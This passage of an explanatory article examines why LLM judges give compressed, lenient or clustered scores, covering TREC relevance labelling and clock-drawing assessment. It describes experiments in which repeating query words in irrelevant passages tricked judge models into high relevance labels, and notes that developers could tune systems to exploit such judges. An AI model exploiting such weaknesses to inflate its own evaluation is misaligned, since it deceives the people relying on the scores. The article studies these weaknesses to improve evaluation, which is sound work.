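# Why language models give hedged, middle-of-the-road judgements, and what this does to evaluation

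## What counts as a middle-of-the-road judgement and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Researchers and companies also use LLMs in place of human assessors to score, label or compare items such as school essays, search results, samples of office work or the answers of other language models. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. Its scores are used to rank products and train new models.

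Language models often don't reach a firm conclusion. A model may describe a contested policy as debatable, or give both a weak essay and a strong one 4 out of 5. Neither response gives the reader much of a verdict, but they have different causes and need different measures.

### How a language model produces a score

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate rule either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model produces a score in the same way. Suppose that after "Score:" it gives a probability of 0.55 to "4", 0.25 to "3", 0.15 to "5" and 0.05 to "2". If the rule takes the most probable token, the score is 4.

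That last step discards much of the information in the probabilities. For another essay the same model might put 0.55 on "4", 0.40 on "5" and 0.05 on "3". The score is again 4, but the average of the possible scores, weighted by probability, is 3.8 for the first essay and 4.35 for the second. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the single most likely score maps different distributions onto the same number. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how often this happens. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o score pairs of answers from 1 to 9, where one answer was known to be better. The most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the weighted average still reached an accuracy of 72%. Some apparent indecision therefore comes from reading off only the most likely score, when the model's probabilities already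 distinguish the two answers.

Drawing scores at random has a different problem, which is that a judge can give the same answer different scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), twelve judges scored each answer ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common score in only 70 to 80% of the draws.

Developers build these models in stages, starting with a base model that has learned only to predict text. It may answer a question with a list of further questions, because such lists occur on web pages. Alignment training turns the base model into an assistant, first with examples of instructions and good replies, then with preferences, which are human or AI verdicts on which of two replies is better. The preferences often enter through a reward model, a separate model trained on many such verdicts to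 score any reply with a single number. Training then adjusts the assistant to produce replies that score higher. Most LLM judges have gone through alignment training, since base models follow grading instructions poorly.

There are two common ways to set up a judge. In pointwise judging, the model scores one item at a time. The prompt in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It contains the task, the answer to be graded, a description of each score from 1 to 5, and an instruction to write feedback followed by a whole-number score. In pairwise judging, the model compares two items and picks the better one. Evaluators usually run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, because many models tend to favour the item in a particular position.

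Whether a model scores answers separately or compares them side by side changes how decisive it looks. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. When the model scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it saw the two answers side by side and could declare a tie, 3.9% did. Among pairs that tied under separate scoring even though the reference labels favoured one answer, the side-by-side verdict picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot tell two answers apart.

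### Five patterns

Verbal hedging is the use of qualifying words and both-sides phrasing that leave a written conclusion open, as in "the essay is arguably persuasive, though some readers may disagree". Because it is a feature of the wording, a heavily hedged paragraph can still end with a score of 5.

A neutral answer is a reply that does not pick a side, such as "debatable", "both" or a declared tie. It can be blunt, as in "It is a tie", and need not contain any hedging.

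The remaining patterns concern numerical scores, and their names come from research on human raters, who show them too. Central tendency is a shift of scores toward the middle of the scale, so that weak items score too high and strong items too low. Leniency is an upward shift of all scores, with the lowest grades hardly used. Severity is the opposite, and is also common in LLM judges. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), eleven of twelve models gave Brazilian exam essays lower scores on average than the human graders did. Score clustering is the overuse of one particular score, wherever it lies on the scale. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Sato, Kim and colleagues found that aligned models rating translations from 0 to 9 gave scores heavily concentrated around 8. Score compression is the general name for scores that cover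 a narrower range than the items do.

These patterns can overlap. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports two judges from Alibaba's Qwen family whose marks for mathematical solutions were concentrated near 10 out of 10, which may reflect both leniency and clustering. On its own, though, each pattern affects the ratings differently. In the table below, an expert and three imaginary judges rate the same ten essays from 1 to 5. The essays are ordered from weakest to strongest, and the columns on the right give four measures defined in the next part.

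| Rater | Ten ratings | Signed mean error | Calibration slope | Tie rate | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 | – | – | – | −1.3 |
| Judge with central tendency | 2 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 22.5% | −1.3 |
| Lenient judge | 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 5 5 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 10% | −1.4 |
| Judge that clusters on 4 | 3 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 5 | +1.0 | 0.2 | 62.5% | +2.0 |

The judge with central tendency has the right average but never uses 1 or 5. The lenient judge adds a point to every score, up to the maximum of 5, and still separates most of the essays. The judge that clusters on 4 is the least informative of the three, but a search for scores near the middle would miss it. It gives a 4 to eight essays out of ten, including one that deserves a 1. If its most common score were 3, and its other two ratings were also one point lower, its mean error would drop to zero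 and the other three figures would stay the same, so where a judge's scores cluster doesn't determine how well it discriminates.

### The measures and their limits

Write *t* for an item's reference score, usually a human one, and *s* for the judge's score.

The signed mean error is the average of *s* − *t* over all items. It is the natural measure of leniency and severity, but it measures little else because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.3 had a signed error of only about +2%, the smallest among the four lenient judges, but its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 13 percentage points, the most of all five judges.

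A judge with a small mean error can also get the pass rate badly wrong. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI-written office work on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant acceptable. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest mean error, +0.12 points. But its scores were less spread out than the workers' and bunched near the threshold, so it passed 78.4% of the responses, while the workers passed 61.1%.

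The calibration slope is the amount by which the judge's score rises, on average, when the reference score rises by one:

slope = Σ(*t* − mean *t*)(*s* − mean *s*) / Σ(*t* − mean *t*)²

A slope of 1 means that the scores preserve the full size of the differences between items, and a slope below 1 means that they compress them. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found such compression in models that scored the worst clock drawings too high and the best too low. Adding a constant to every score leaves the slope unchanged, so a judge that is equally lenient on every item can still have a slope of 1. The slope equals the correlation between *s* and *t* multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations, so a low slope can come from a weak correlation as well as from a narrow spread of scores. A judge that scored at random across the whole scale would have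 a slope near zero, even though it often gave 1s and 5s.

In Landesberg's data, the judge's slope among answers to the same prompt was 0.18 and its correlation with the reference labels was 0.27. By the identity just given, its scores had about two thirds of the spread of the reference scores. Most of the flattening therefore came from disagreement about which answers were better, rather than from the narrower spread.

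The tie rate is the share of pairs that the judge scores equally, among pairs that the reference scores differently. In the table, the expert's ratings differ for 40 of the 45 pairs of essays, and the judge that clusters on 4 ties 25 of those 40. The tie rate doesn't measure whether the untied pairs are in the right order, so it needs an accuracy figure beside it. Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B ordered 63% of pairs correctly when it gave different scores, which was about as good as the typical judge there. But it gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs, and it rated 97.9% of all responses acceptable.

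Tie rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different scales and define ties differently. Coarser scales produce more ties. In the experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, InternLM2.5 gave equal scores to 69% of pairs when it scored from 1 to 5, and to 34% when it scored from 1 to 10. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did not let their models declare a tie between two search results, and counted a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of presentation. Their tie rate therefore measures inconsistency, whereas Landesberg's 3.9% includes ties that the model declared.

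The share of neutral answers is the number of replies that decline to choose, divided by the number of questions. It depends on the format, since a prompt that forbids ties brings the share to zero. Any indecision then has to show up in other ways, such as verdicts that change with the order of the answers. The share also does not distinguish evasion from proper neutrality, as when two answers are equally good or a question is open. None of the measures described here captures verbal hedging. Someone has to read the text or count the qualifying words, and a count does not distinguish an honest statement of doubt from an empty one.

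Sato and colleagues measure clustering with kurtosis, which shows how sharply scores pile up on one value. The usual form, excess kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. A normal bell curve has a value of 0. For English-to-German translations, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48, while the scores from the aligned version of Google's Gemma had a kurtosis of 128.17. A judge would reach that value if it gave the same score to 132 of every 133 items and one other score to the rest.

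Kurtosis is easy to compute because it needs no reference scores, but it is an awkward measure of compression. It does not depend on where the scores cluster or how wide their range is. In the table, the expert and the judge with central tendency have almost the same kurtosis. Rare scores far from the mean can raise it a great deal. It reaches its lowest possible value, −2, when half the scores take one value and half take another (*The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application*). A judge that gave every essay either a 3 or a 4, in equal numbers, would therefore appear to be the least clustered judge possible. For a judge that gave only 4s, kurtosis would be undefined, because the variance in the formula's denominator would be zero. The share of items that receive the most common score is a cruder measure, but it behaves more predictably.

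Measures that compare a judge's scores with a reference are only as good as the reference. An outside standard is necessary because scores that are close together or high may be correct. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* makes this point about human ratings, noting that staff who have all passed the same competency check may deserve nearly the same marks.

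Random error in the human marks can make a judge appear to show central tendency. The essays with the lowest human marks include some that the human marked too low by accident, and a second, unbiased marker will score those higher. The reverse happens at the top. Sunkavalli's model judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks, on a scale of 1,000, and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. To find out how much of this came from error in the human marks, Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays in which each essay had two independent human marks, sorted the essays by one human's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other's. The compression towards the middle remained in two sets, was absent in one and reversed in the fourth. Claims of central tendency that rest on a single human rating per item therefore deserve some suspicion.

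The choice of scale also affects scores, so part of what looks like a judge's general scoring tendency is a reaction to the particular numbers used. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade identical answers under identical instructions and changed only the range of numbers. After conversion to a common scale of 0 to 100, the average on one set of chat questions was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, and 88.3 with a range of 0.3 to 0.7. Averaged over six test sets, a range of 6.0 to 7.0 moved 16% of the scores by more than ten points, and a range of 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5%.

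### Evasive scores and confident errors

Caution alone does not explain all five patterns. A cautious grader would avoid extreme marks and also be less confident when it is wrong, but language models do not consistently behave this way. They can state false facts in the same flat tone as true ones (hallucination), and the same contrast between caution and misplaced confidence appears when they judge.

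Yu and colleagues recorded how much probability four small open models put on their own verdicts about search results. When the models had to choose between two passages of unequal relevance, their choice changed with the order in which the passages appeared for 24 to 45% of the pairs. In about three quarters of these cases, the model had put a probability above 0.95 on each of its contradictory verdicts, even though such a reversal looks like indecision. When judging single passages from one of the two test collections, Gemma was on average about as confident when it wrongly accepted a passage (0.989) as when it rightly accepted one (0.987).

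The probability of a token is not quite the same as a belief about the world. A model may assign nearly all the probability to the score "2" without having a clear judgement of the passage. That would be more consistent with a learned habit of giving some scores than with doubt about the particular case.

A judge's leaning can also change with the scoring format. Lyu and Thompson tested a judge that had extra training on workers' ratings. When it scored responses one at a time, its scores were on average 1.21 points higher than the workers'. When the prompt included a few worked examples and showed all the responses to a task together, its scores were on average 0.65 points lower than the workers'. A general tendency toward caution would not by itself predict that reversal, and such a single trait may not exist.

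## How models judge the relevance of search results

Trained people have labelled search results on fixed scales for decades, so search is a good field for checking LLM judges against human ones. To compare two search systems, an evaluator has to know which documents each should have found, and relevance labels provide this information. Each label records how well one document answers one query. Under graded relevance, the label is a number, often from 0 to 3.

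A common measure of search quality, nDCG@10, adds up the labels of a system's first ten results, giving less weight to those further down the list, and divides the total by the highest total any ordering of the documents could have reached. Precision at 10 is a cruder measure, the share of the first ten results that count as relevant at all.

### Human assessors at TREC

Many of these labels come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises every year. Research teams receive a collection of documents and a set of queries, and return a ranked list of documents for each query. Nobody can read a whole collection, so the organisers pool the documents at the top of the lists, and assessors label only the pool. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023)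 reports that for the fifty queries of TREC's eighth edition, 129 systems produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents, which took over 700 hours to label and cost about $15,000.

A short query leaves much of the searcher's need unclear, so TREC traditionally gives its assessors a topic with three parts: a title (the query itself), a description of what the searcher has in mind, and a narrative that often spells out what makes a document relevant (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*). Assessors may also receive training. Those who judged *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a collection of scientific abstracts, attended a one-hour online session on judging. They then imagined that they were writing the related-work section of a paper and decided, for each abstract, whether they would plan to read the full text in order to cite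 it.

Even so, experts disagree. In *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts used a scale from 0 to 2 to label the relevance of legal documents they had helped to curate. They were unanimous on 54% of the query-document pairs. On 18%, one auditor gave a 0 and another a 2.

### UMBRELA and the 2024 trial

LLM judges entered this work through industry. Microsoft has used them alongside expert labellers for most of the offline measurements of its Bing search engine since late 2022. UMBRELA is an open-source reproduction of Microsoft's method, and its prompt has become a common starting point for research. It defines four labels:

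- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: the passage seems related but contains no part of an answer.
- 2: the passage contains at least a partial answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material.
- 3: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains at least a partial answer.

The prompt then tells the model to consider the searcher's likely intent, measure how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is, and print a final score without any reasoning.

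*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA's labels, produced by GPT-4o, with those of NIST assessors. The data came from the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes answers from documents that a search system finds. On the 27 queries that the assessors judged entirely by hand, they gave a 0 to an average of 172 passages per query, while GPT-4o gave a 0 to 108. GPT-4o gave every other label more often than the assessors did, but the difference fell from 42 passages per query for a 1 to 20 for a 2 and 6 for a 3. When the researchers looked at individual disagreements, they found that GPT-4o sometimes drew inferences that people would consider unwarranted. They also found cases of the reverse, but fewer.

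The track also tested two ways of combining people and models. In the first, assessors saw only the passages that GPT-4o had labelled 1 or higher, without seeing the labels themselves. On average, they gave a 0 to 52 of 188 passages. In the second, they could see and correct the labels, and they gave a 0 to 46 of 195. The assessors therefore judged about a quarter of the passages that GPT-4o had labelled 1 or higher to be irrelevant, even when they could see its labels.

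### Small models and soft errors

Yu and colleagues studied the same tendency more closely in four small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B). The passages and human labels came from the 2019 and 2020 editions of TREC's Deep Learning track, whose queries come from Bing's logs and have no description or narrative. Prompted with variants of the UMBRELA prompt, the models rated 45 to 67% of the passages higher than the human assessors had, and only 5 to 12% lower. Averaged over all passages, the models' labels were 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than the assessors'.

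Most of the errors were mild. The models often gave a non-relevant passage a 1 or a 2, but seldom a 3. By TREC's convention only 2 and 3 count as relevant, so giving a 1 instead of a 0 makes no difference once the labels are reduced to relevant or not relevant. Agreement with the assessors was therefore higher when the models chose between two labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.16 and 0.42 with two labels and between 0.09 and 0.24 with four.

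Part of the imbalance between overrating and underrating arises because a judge cannot rate a passage lower than 0, and the figures of Keller and colleagues imply that 56% of the human labels for 2019 and 68% of those for 2020 were 0. A judge that picked at random from the four labels would overrate three quarters of those passages, or 42% of all passages in the 2019 collection and 51% in the 2020 collection. A high share of overrated passages is therefore weak evidence of leniency, since random error can also produce it. Better evidence would compare the number of errors in each direction with the number that were possible.

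Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, had Llama-3-8B grade each passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how precisely it answers the query, how much of it is about the query, whether it is on the same subject as the whole query, and whether it gives useful background. A second prompt turned the four grades into one label. On 4,412 passages from the 2023 Deep Learning track, 39% of the labels matched the human ones and 1,009 were wrong by at least two levels. Of these large errors, 92.2% were too high. This is partly because people labelled more passages 0 or 1, where an error that large can only be upward, than 2 or 3, where it can only be downward. But the error rates also differed. The model's label was at least two levels too high on 29% of the passages that people had labelled 0 or 1, and at least two levels too low on 7% of those they had labelled 2 or 3.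 Noise that was equally likely in both directions would not produce that difference.

The model was lenient with the worst passages, but it underrated the best ones. Of the 377 passages that people had given a 3, the model gave 243 a 2 and only 98 a 3. Its average label was 1.1 for human 0s and 2.1 for human 3s. Half of all its labels were 2s, compared with 18% of the human labels. The model seems to cluster its labels on the second-highest value, while also rating passages higher overall than people did.

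### Preferences that change with the order

Yu and colleagues also showed the four small models two passages at a time. To choose the pairs, the researchers sorted the passages for each query into the best available, the acceptable and the unacceptable, and drew twenty pairs from each combination of two groups.

The models changed their choice with the order of the passages in 24 to 45% of pairs, which were counted as ties. The 24% figure may be a misprint, because the other results for the same model and year imply 30%. The models picked the better passage in both orders for 50 to 61% of all pairs, and the worse one in both orders for 4 to 10%. Excluding ties, their accuracy was 85 to 93%. Nearly a third of pairs were ties even when one passage came from the best group and the other from the unacceptable group.

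The study concludes that the models identify the better passage when they give a clear verdict, and that their other verdicts are equivocal. The set-up does not quite support the second claim, because the models had to name a winner every time. A tie was recorded when the winner changed after the passages were swapped, so a model that always chose the first passage would have a tie rate of 100% without being indecisive. Sensitivity to position explains the reversals at least as well as indecision does.

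Counting only the pairs where a model chose the same passage in both orders also inflates the accuracy figure. A model that favours one position makes the same choice in both orders only when the difference between the passages outweighs that preference. The pairs counted are therefore mostly easy ones, and an accuracy of 90% on them does not carry over to the rest. Still, a model choosing at random would pick the worse passage both times as often as the better one. The models picked the better passage both times at least five times as often as the worse one, so they had a good deal of information about relevance that did not show when they labelled each passage separately.

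### Confidence and the pull of matching words

Gemma's near-equal confidence in its right and wrong verdicts was typical of the four models. When they chose between "relevant" and "non-relevant", all four gave both right and wrong verdicts an average probability above 0.95. With four labels, each model's average for passages it wrongly accepted was at most 0.04 below its average for those it rightly accepted. In pairwise comparisons, the gap between right and wrong choices was at most 0.03. Checking only low-confidence labels would therefore miss nearly all the inflated ones.

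The wording of a passage had a much clearer effect. Yu and colleagues added one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the models had labelled non-relevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answered the question without using its words, by stating that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives. A second used the words "goldfish" and "grow" in a sentence about word grouping that did not answer the question. A third repeated the query.

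- With the real answer, most models gave the passage a 1 or a 2 and very rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues read this as a failure to recognise the meaning. By UMBRELA's own definitions, though, an answer surrounded by unrelated text deserves a 2, so only the 1s are clearly too low.
- With the loose query words, labels rose although the passage was no more useful than before. Gemma's were about as high as with the real answer, while Qwen's mostly stayed at 0.
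- With the repeated query, Gemma gave most of these irrelevant passages a 3. Mistral and Qwen resisted better.

The last result confirms a 2024 finding by Alaofi and colleagues that stuffing an irrelevant document with the words of a query could lead language models to label it relevant.

Length also affected the labels. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Shorter versions received lower labels. Longer versions of poor passages received higher labels, while longer versions of good passages sometimes received lower ones. Switching between active and passive voice made no difference. Gemini also checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, so the shorter versions may have received lower labels partly because they left out details.

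These experiments suggest that caution is not the main cause. A cautious judge would have little reason to give a confident 3 to a passage that merely repeats the question. Treating shared words as a sign of relevance would explain that result. It would also explain many of the soft errors, because passages enter a TREC pool when a search system rates them as similar to the query.

### Older and newer judges

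Models can also be too strict. In early 2023, Faggioli and colleagues ran a pilot with GPT-3.5 and YouChat, a chatbot built into a search engine. On documents from TREC's eighth edition, GPT-3.5 accepted only 47% of those that assessors had found relevant, and YouChat only 33%. On passages from the 2021 Deep Learning track, YouChat was more lenient than GPT-3.5. It accepted 96 of 100 passages with the highest human label and 42 of 100 with the lowest, while GPT-3.5 accepted 89 and 16 respectively.

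GPT-3.5 then labelled the whole 2021 pool of 10,828 passages from 0 to 3. By the published counts, it rated 35% of the passages lower than the assessors had and 18% higher, the reverse of what Yu and colleagues found. Its mean error was −0.22, compared with +0.57 for Llama-3-8B in the criteria-based study, but the two models' calibration slopes were similar, at 0.43 and 0.38. Both models' labels had nearly the same spread as the human labels, so the low slopes come more from disagreement about which passages are relevant than from failure to use the full scale.

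YouChat may have changed direction because it was given different amounts of guidance. Topics from the eighth edition state in detail what counts as relevant, whereas the 2021 track supplied only a question. Keller and colleagues tested a similar idea with four larger open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Given only the query, the models labelled 71% of the 2019 passages and 63% of the 2020 passages as 1 or higher, compared with 44% and 32% for the assessors. When a language model first wrote a description and a narrative for each query, the models' shares fell to 60% and 51%.

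Giving the judges a topic written from the query removed much of their leniency, but it did not make them use the top of the scale more often, and their labels bunched more tightly. With the query alone, gpt-oss-120b labelled 40% of the 2019 passages as 1 and 16% as 3. With the topic, it labelled 49% as 1 and 3% as 3.

NormasTCU contains label counts for more recent commercial models. In February 2026, Fernandes and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 label the 812 pairs that the auditors had judged. The human reference has 513 pairs labelled 0, compared with 215 for GPT-5-mini. Each auditor separately gave a 0 to at least 57% of the pairs and GPT-5-mini did so for 26%, so the averaging of the auditors' labels does not explain the gap. GPT-5-mini also disagreed with the auditors on clear cases, matching them on 51% of the 360 pairs that they unanimously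 labelled 0 and 85% of the 66 that they unanimously labelled 2. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much more balanced, matching them on 77% and 71% of these pairs respectively, with a mean error of only +0.08. Asking the models to justify each label before giving it made little difference to the size of their errors.

The table sets these counts beside the earlier ones. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

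| Source and collection | Labels from | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faggioli and colleagues, Deep Learning 2021 | Assessors | 40% | 28% | 22% | 10% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 53% | 23% | 18% | 7% |
| Farzi and Dietz, Deep Learning 2023 | Assessors | 45% | 28% | 18% | 9% |
| | Llama-3-8B, four criteria | 23% | 17% | 50% | 10% |
| Upadhyay and colleagues, RAG 2024 | Assessors | 52% | 22% | 17% | 8% |
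| | GPT-4o, UMBRELA | 32% | 35% | 23% | 10% |
| Fernandes and colleagues, scale of 0 to 2 | Auditors, averaged | 63% | 18% | 19% | – |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 29% | 19% | – |
| | GPT-5-mini | 26% | 41% | 33% | – |
| | Sabiazinho-4 | 36% | 23% | 42% | – |

Every judge except GPT-3.5 used the lowest label less often than people did. None of them avoided the highest label as much, and two of the three judges in the Brazilian study used it far more often than the auditors did. In relevance labelling, then, models usually label too few results irrelevant, rather than avoiding both ends of the scale.

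There is less evidence on stronger models. In the 2025 edition of the RAG track, assessors labelled passages from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of a long question they answered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each matched the human label for 29% of the passages, and that the best entry, from gpt-oss-120b, matched it for 34%. Another entry matched it for 32%, but its kappa was 0, so its agreement was no better than chance. The overview does not break these figures down by label, so the errors could be in either direction.

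Two other results suggest that models are not always lenient. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that more capable models were more conservative in calling documents relevant, although GPT-4o-mini, the model it treats as the most advanced of its three, also made the poorest predictions. In *Cultural Analytics for Good* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed almost completely with experts on the relevance of historical British texts, rated from 0 to 4. They differed only between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4. The Brazilian auditors agreed with each other far less, and GPT-5-mini was among the more lenient judges in their collection. The subject, the instructions and how experts check the labels may matter as much as the model.

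The judges here with published label counts do not include any of the strongest models of late 2026. But the counts show that leniency extends well beyond the small models in which Yu and colleagues studied it, and DeepSeek's results suggest that it is not inevitable.

### Can LLM judges replace the assessors?

Supporters of automatic labels point out that evaluators mostly want to know which search system is better, and that the exact labels matter less. LLM judges do well at ranking systems. In the 2024 trial, Upadhyay and colleagues ranked 77 submissions from 19 teams, once by human labels and once by GPT-4o's. The two rankings correlated highly, and they concluded that automatic labels can replace manual ones for measuring a system's overall performance. Labels produced by a person and a model together cost more but did not bring the rankings any closer to the fully manual one. The criteria-based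 labels of Farzi and Dietz produced a ranking that correlated at 0.99 with the human one, even though six in ten of the labels differed.

High correlations of this kind are possible because errors that affect all systems alike don't change their ranking. If a judge adds a point to every mediocre passage, every system that returns such passages scores higher. The same applies to human assessors, who disagree about many documents. Faggioli and colleagues note that this disagreement usually doesn't affect the evaluation unless it has a systematic cause.

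Automatic labels are also far cheaper than human ones, and evaluations already use them while the debate about them continues. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the organisers had planned for NIST assessors to label answers from many language models. Instead, NIST wrote reference answers to 37 questions, and GPT-5 graded the models' answers against them.

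Critics object to the replacement on two grounds. The first is validity. Relevance means usefulness to a person with a purpose, and a model's label is at best a prediction of that. Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author of the 2024 study, opposed fully automatic labelling in a separate paper, *Don't use LLMs to make relevance judgments*, but was open to methods that keep a person involved. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz have also argued that LLM assessment still cannot replace human assessment.

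The second objection is that the evaluation can be circular. Modern search systems often use language models to rank documents, so if a similar model supplies the labels, a system can score well because the two models share preferences. Faggioli and colleagues observe that in the extreme case, where the same model does both jobs, the system gets a perfect score, while older methods that match words may score lower because they estimate relevance in a different way. One reply is that the judge can be a much larger model than any search engine could practically run on every query. This helps only partly, since a search system can still use a large model to reorder a handful of top results. Another reply is that the judge can have extra information, such as a list of facts that a good document should contain. But either people have to compile the list, which means human assessors are still needed,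 or a program can compile it, in which case the search system could do the same.

The correlations do not settle either objection, because they describe existing systems and are averaged over many queries. In the 2025 RAG track, the rankings from human and automatic labels agreed closely overall but diverged more on individual questions. In the Brazilian collection, rankings by nDCG@10 usually stayed close to the human ones, but rankings by precision at 10, which depends on where the judge draws the line between relevant and irrelevant, were less reliable. Eight of the fifteen systems there were variants of a single word-matching method, so even the close agreement on nDCG@10 covers a limited range of designs. GPT-3.5's labels also distinguished fewer pairs of systems in the 2023 pilot, where 69% of pairs differed significantly on nDCG@10, compared with 74% with human labels.

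The experiments with inserted words give the critics their most concrete support. Leniency leaves a ranking unharmed only when it favours no system over another, and a judge that rewards passages for repeating the query favours systems that retrieve such passages. A developer could tune a system to the judge's labels and raise its score without helping searchers. Such labels also cannot properly measure a system that recognises relevance better than the judge does. That system would place first some good documents that the judge had marked down, and its score would fall as a result.

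## How models score quality

When LLM judges label search results, they mostly err by calling too few of them irrelevant. When they score quality, their errors are more varied and depend on the task and the model: the scores may cluster in the middle of the scale, be too high, be too low, or be mostly the same number.

### Clock drawings

The clearest case of central tendency comes from the Clock Drawing Test, in which a patient draws a clock face showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). A poor drawing can indicate cognitive impairment. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues audited four language models that accept images: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

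The drawings came from a US survey of Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 and over. The test set had 597 drawings, with 100 at each score except zero, for which the researchers had only 97. Zeros are rare in the survey, so a judge that never gave one would lose almost no accuracy on an ordinary sample. The prompt briefly described each score and asked for only a number. For comparison, the researchers trained conventional image-recognition models on other drawings from the survey.

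| Model | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained vision model | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time, about as often as the best trained model. But when the human score was zero, it matched that score only 35% of the time, and when the human score was five, only 22%. Most of its errors on these were one point towards the middle, so they still counted as within one point. Gemini matched only 3% of the fives.

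As with the lowest relevance label, errors at the ends of the scale can only go towards the middle. The trained vision model faces the same limit, so it is a fairer comparison for GPT-5 than a perfect scorer would be. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of all drawings, and the trained model on 25.6%. GPT-5's calibration slope was lower by 0.049, a statistically significant but modest difference. The trained model also had an advantage because it had seen how the survey's scorers used the scale.

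The last two columns of the table show how well the models screen for impairment, using the audit's rule that a score of 3 or lower is a sign of it. Sensitivity is the share of drawings humans scored 3 or lower that the model also flagged, and specificity is the share of drawings humans scored 4 or 5 that it cleared. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude flagged nearly all the poor drawings, but also more than half of the good ones. GPT-5.4, the newer of the two OpenAI models, did worse than GPT-5 on every measure except sensitivity.

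At this cut-off, scoring a 0 as 1 or a 5 as 4 changes no decision, although Zhang and colleagues argue that errors at the ends of the scale matter most for screening. The false alarms come from good drawings that the models scored 3 or lower. A clinic that used the scores only for this yes-or-no decision would care more about these low scores than about the missing fives, while one that tracked patients' scores over time would care about both.

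The researchers then tested whether GPT-5 erred because the prompt had not shown it what a 0 or a 5 looked like. They gave it 30 scored drawings, five for each score. Accuracy on fives rose from 22% to 52% and on zeros from 35% to 41%. The mean error fell to 0.56, close to the trained model's. Gemini and Claude also still scored toward the middle of the scale when they had examples.

Another possibility was that medical language made the model cautious. The researchers removed the references to neuropsychology and told GPT-5 that it was an expert in image quality. Accuracy on zeros hardly changed, at 37%, and accuracy on fives fell to 5%. This is evidence against medical caution as the cause, but weaker evidence about the effect of vocabulary alone, because the new role may also have changed the scoring standard. An expert in image quality could reasonably mark down a shaky hand-drawn clock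 that a clinician would accept.

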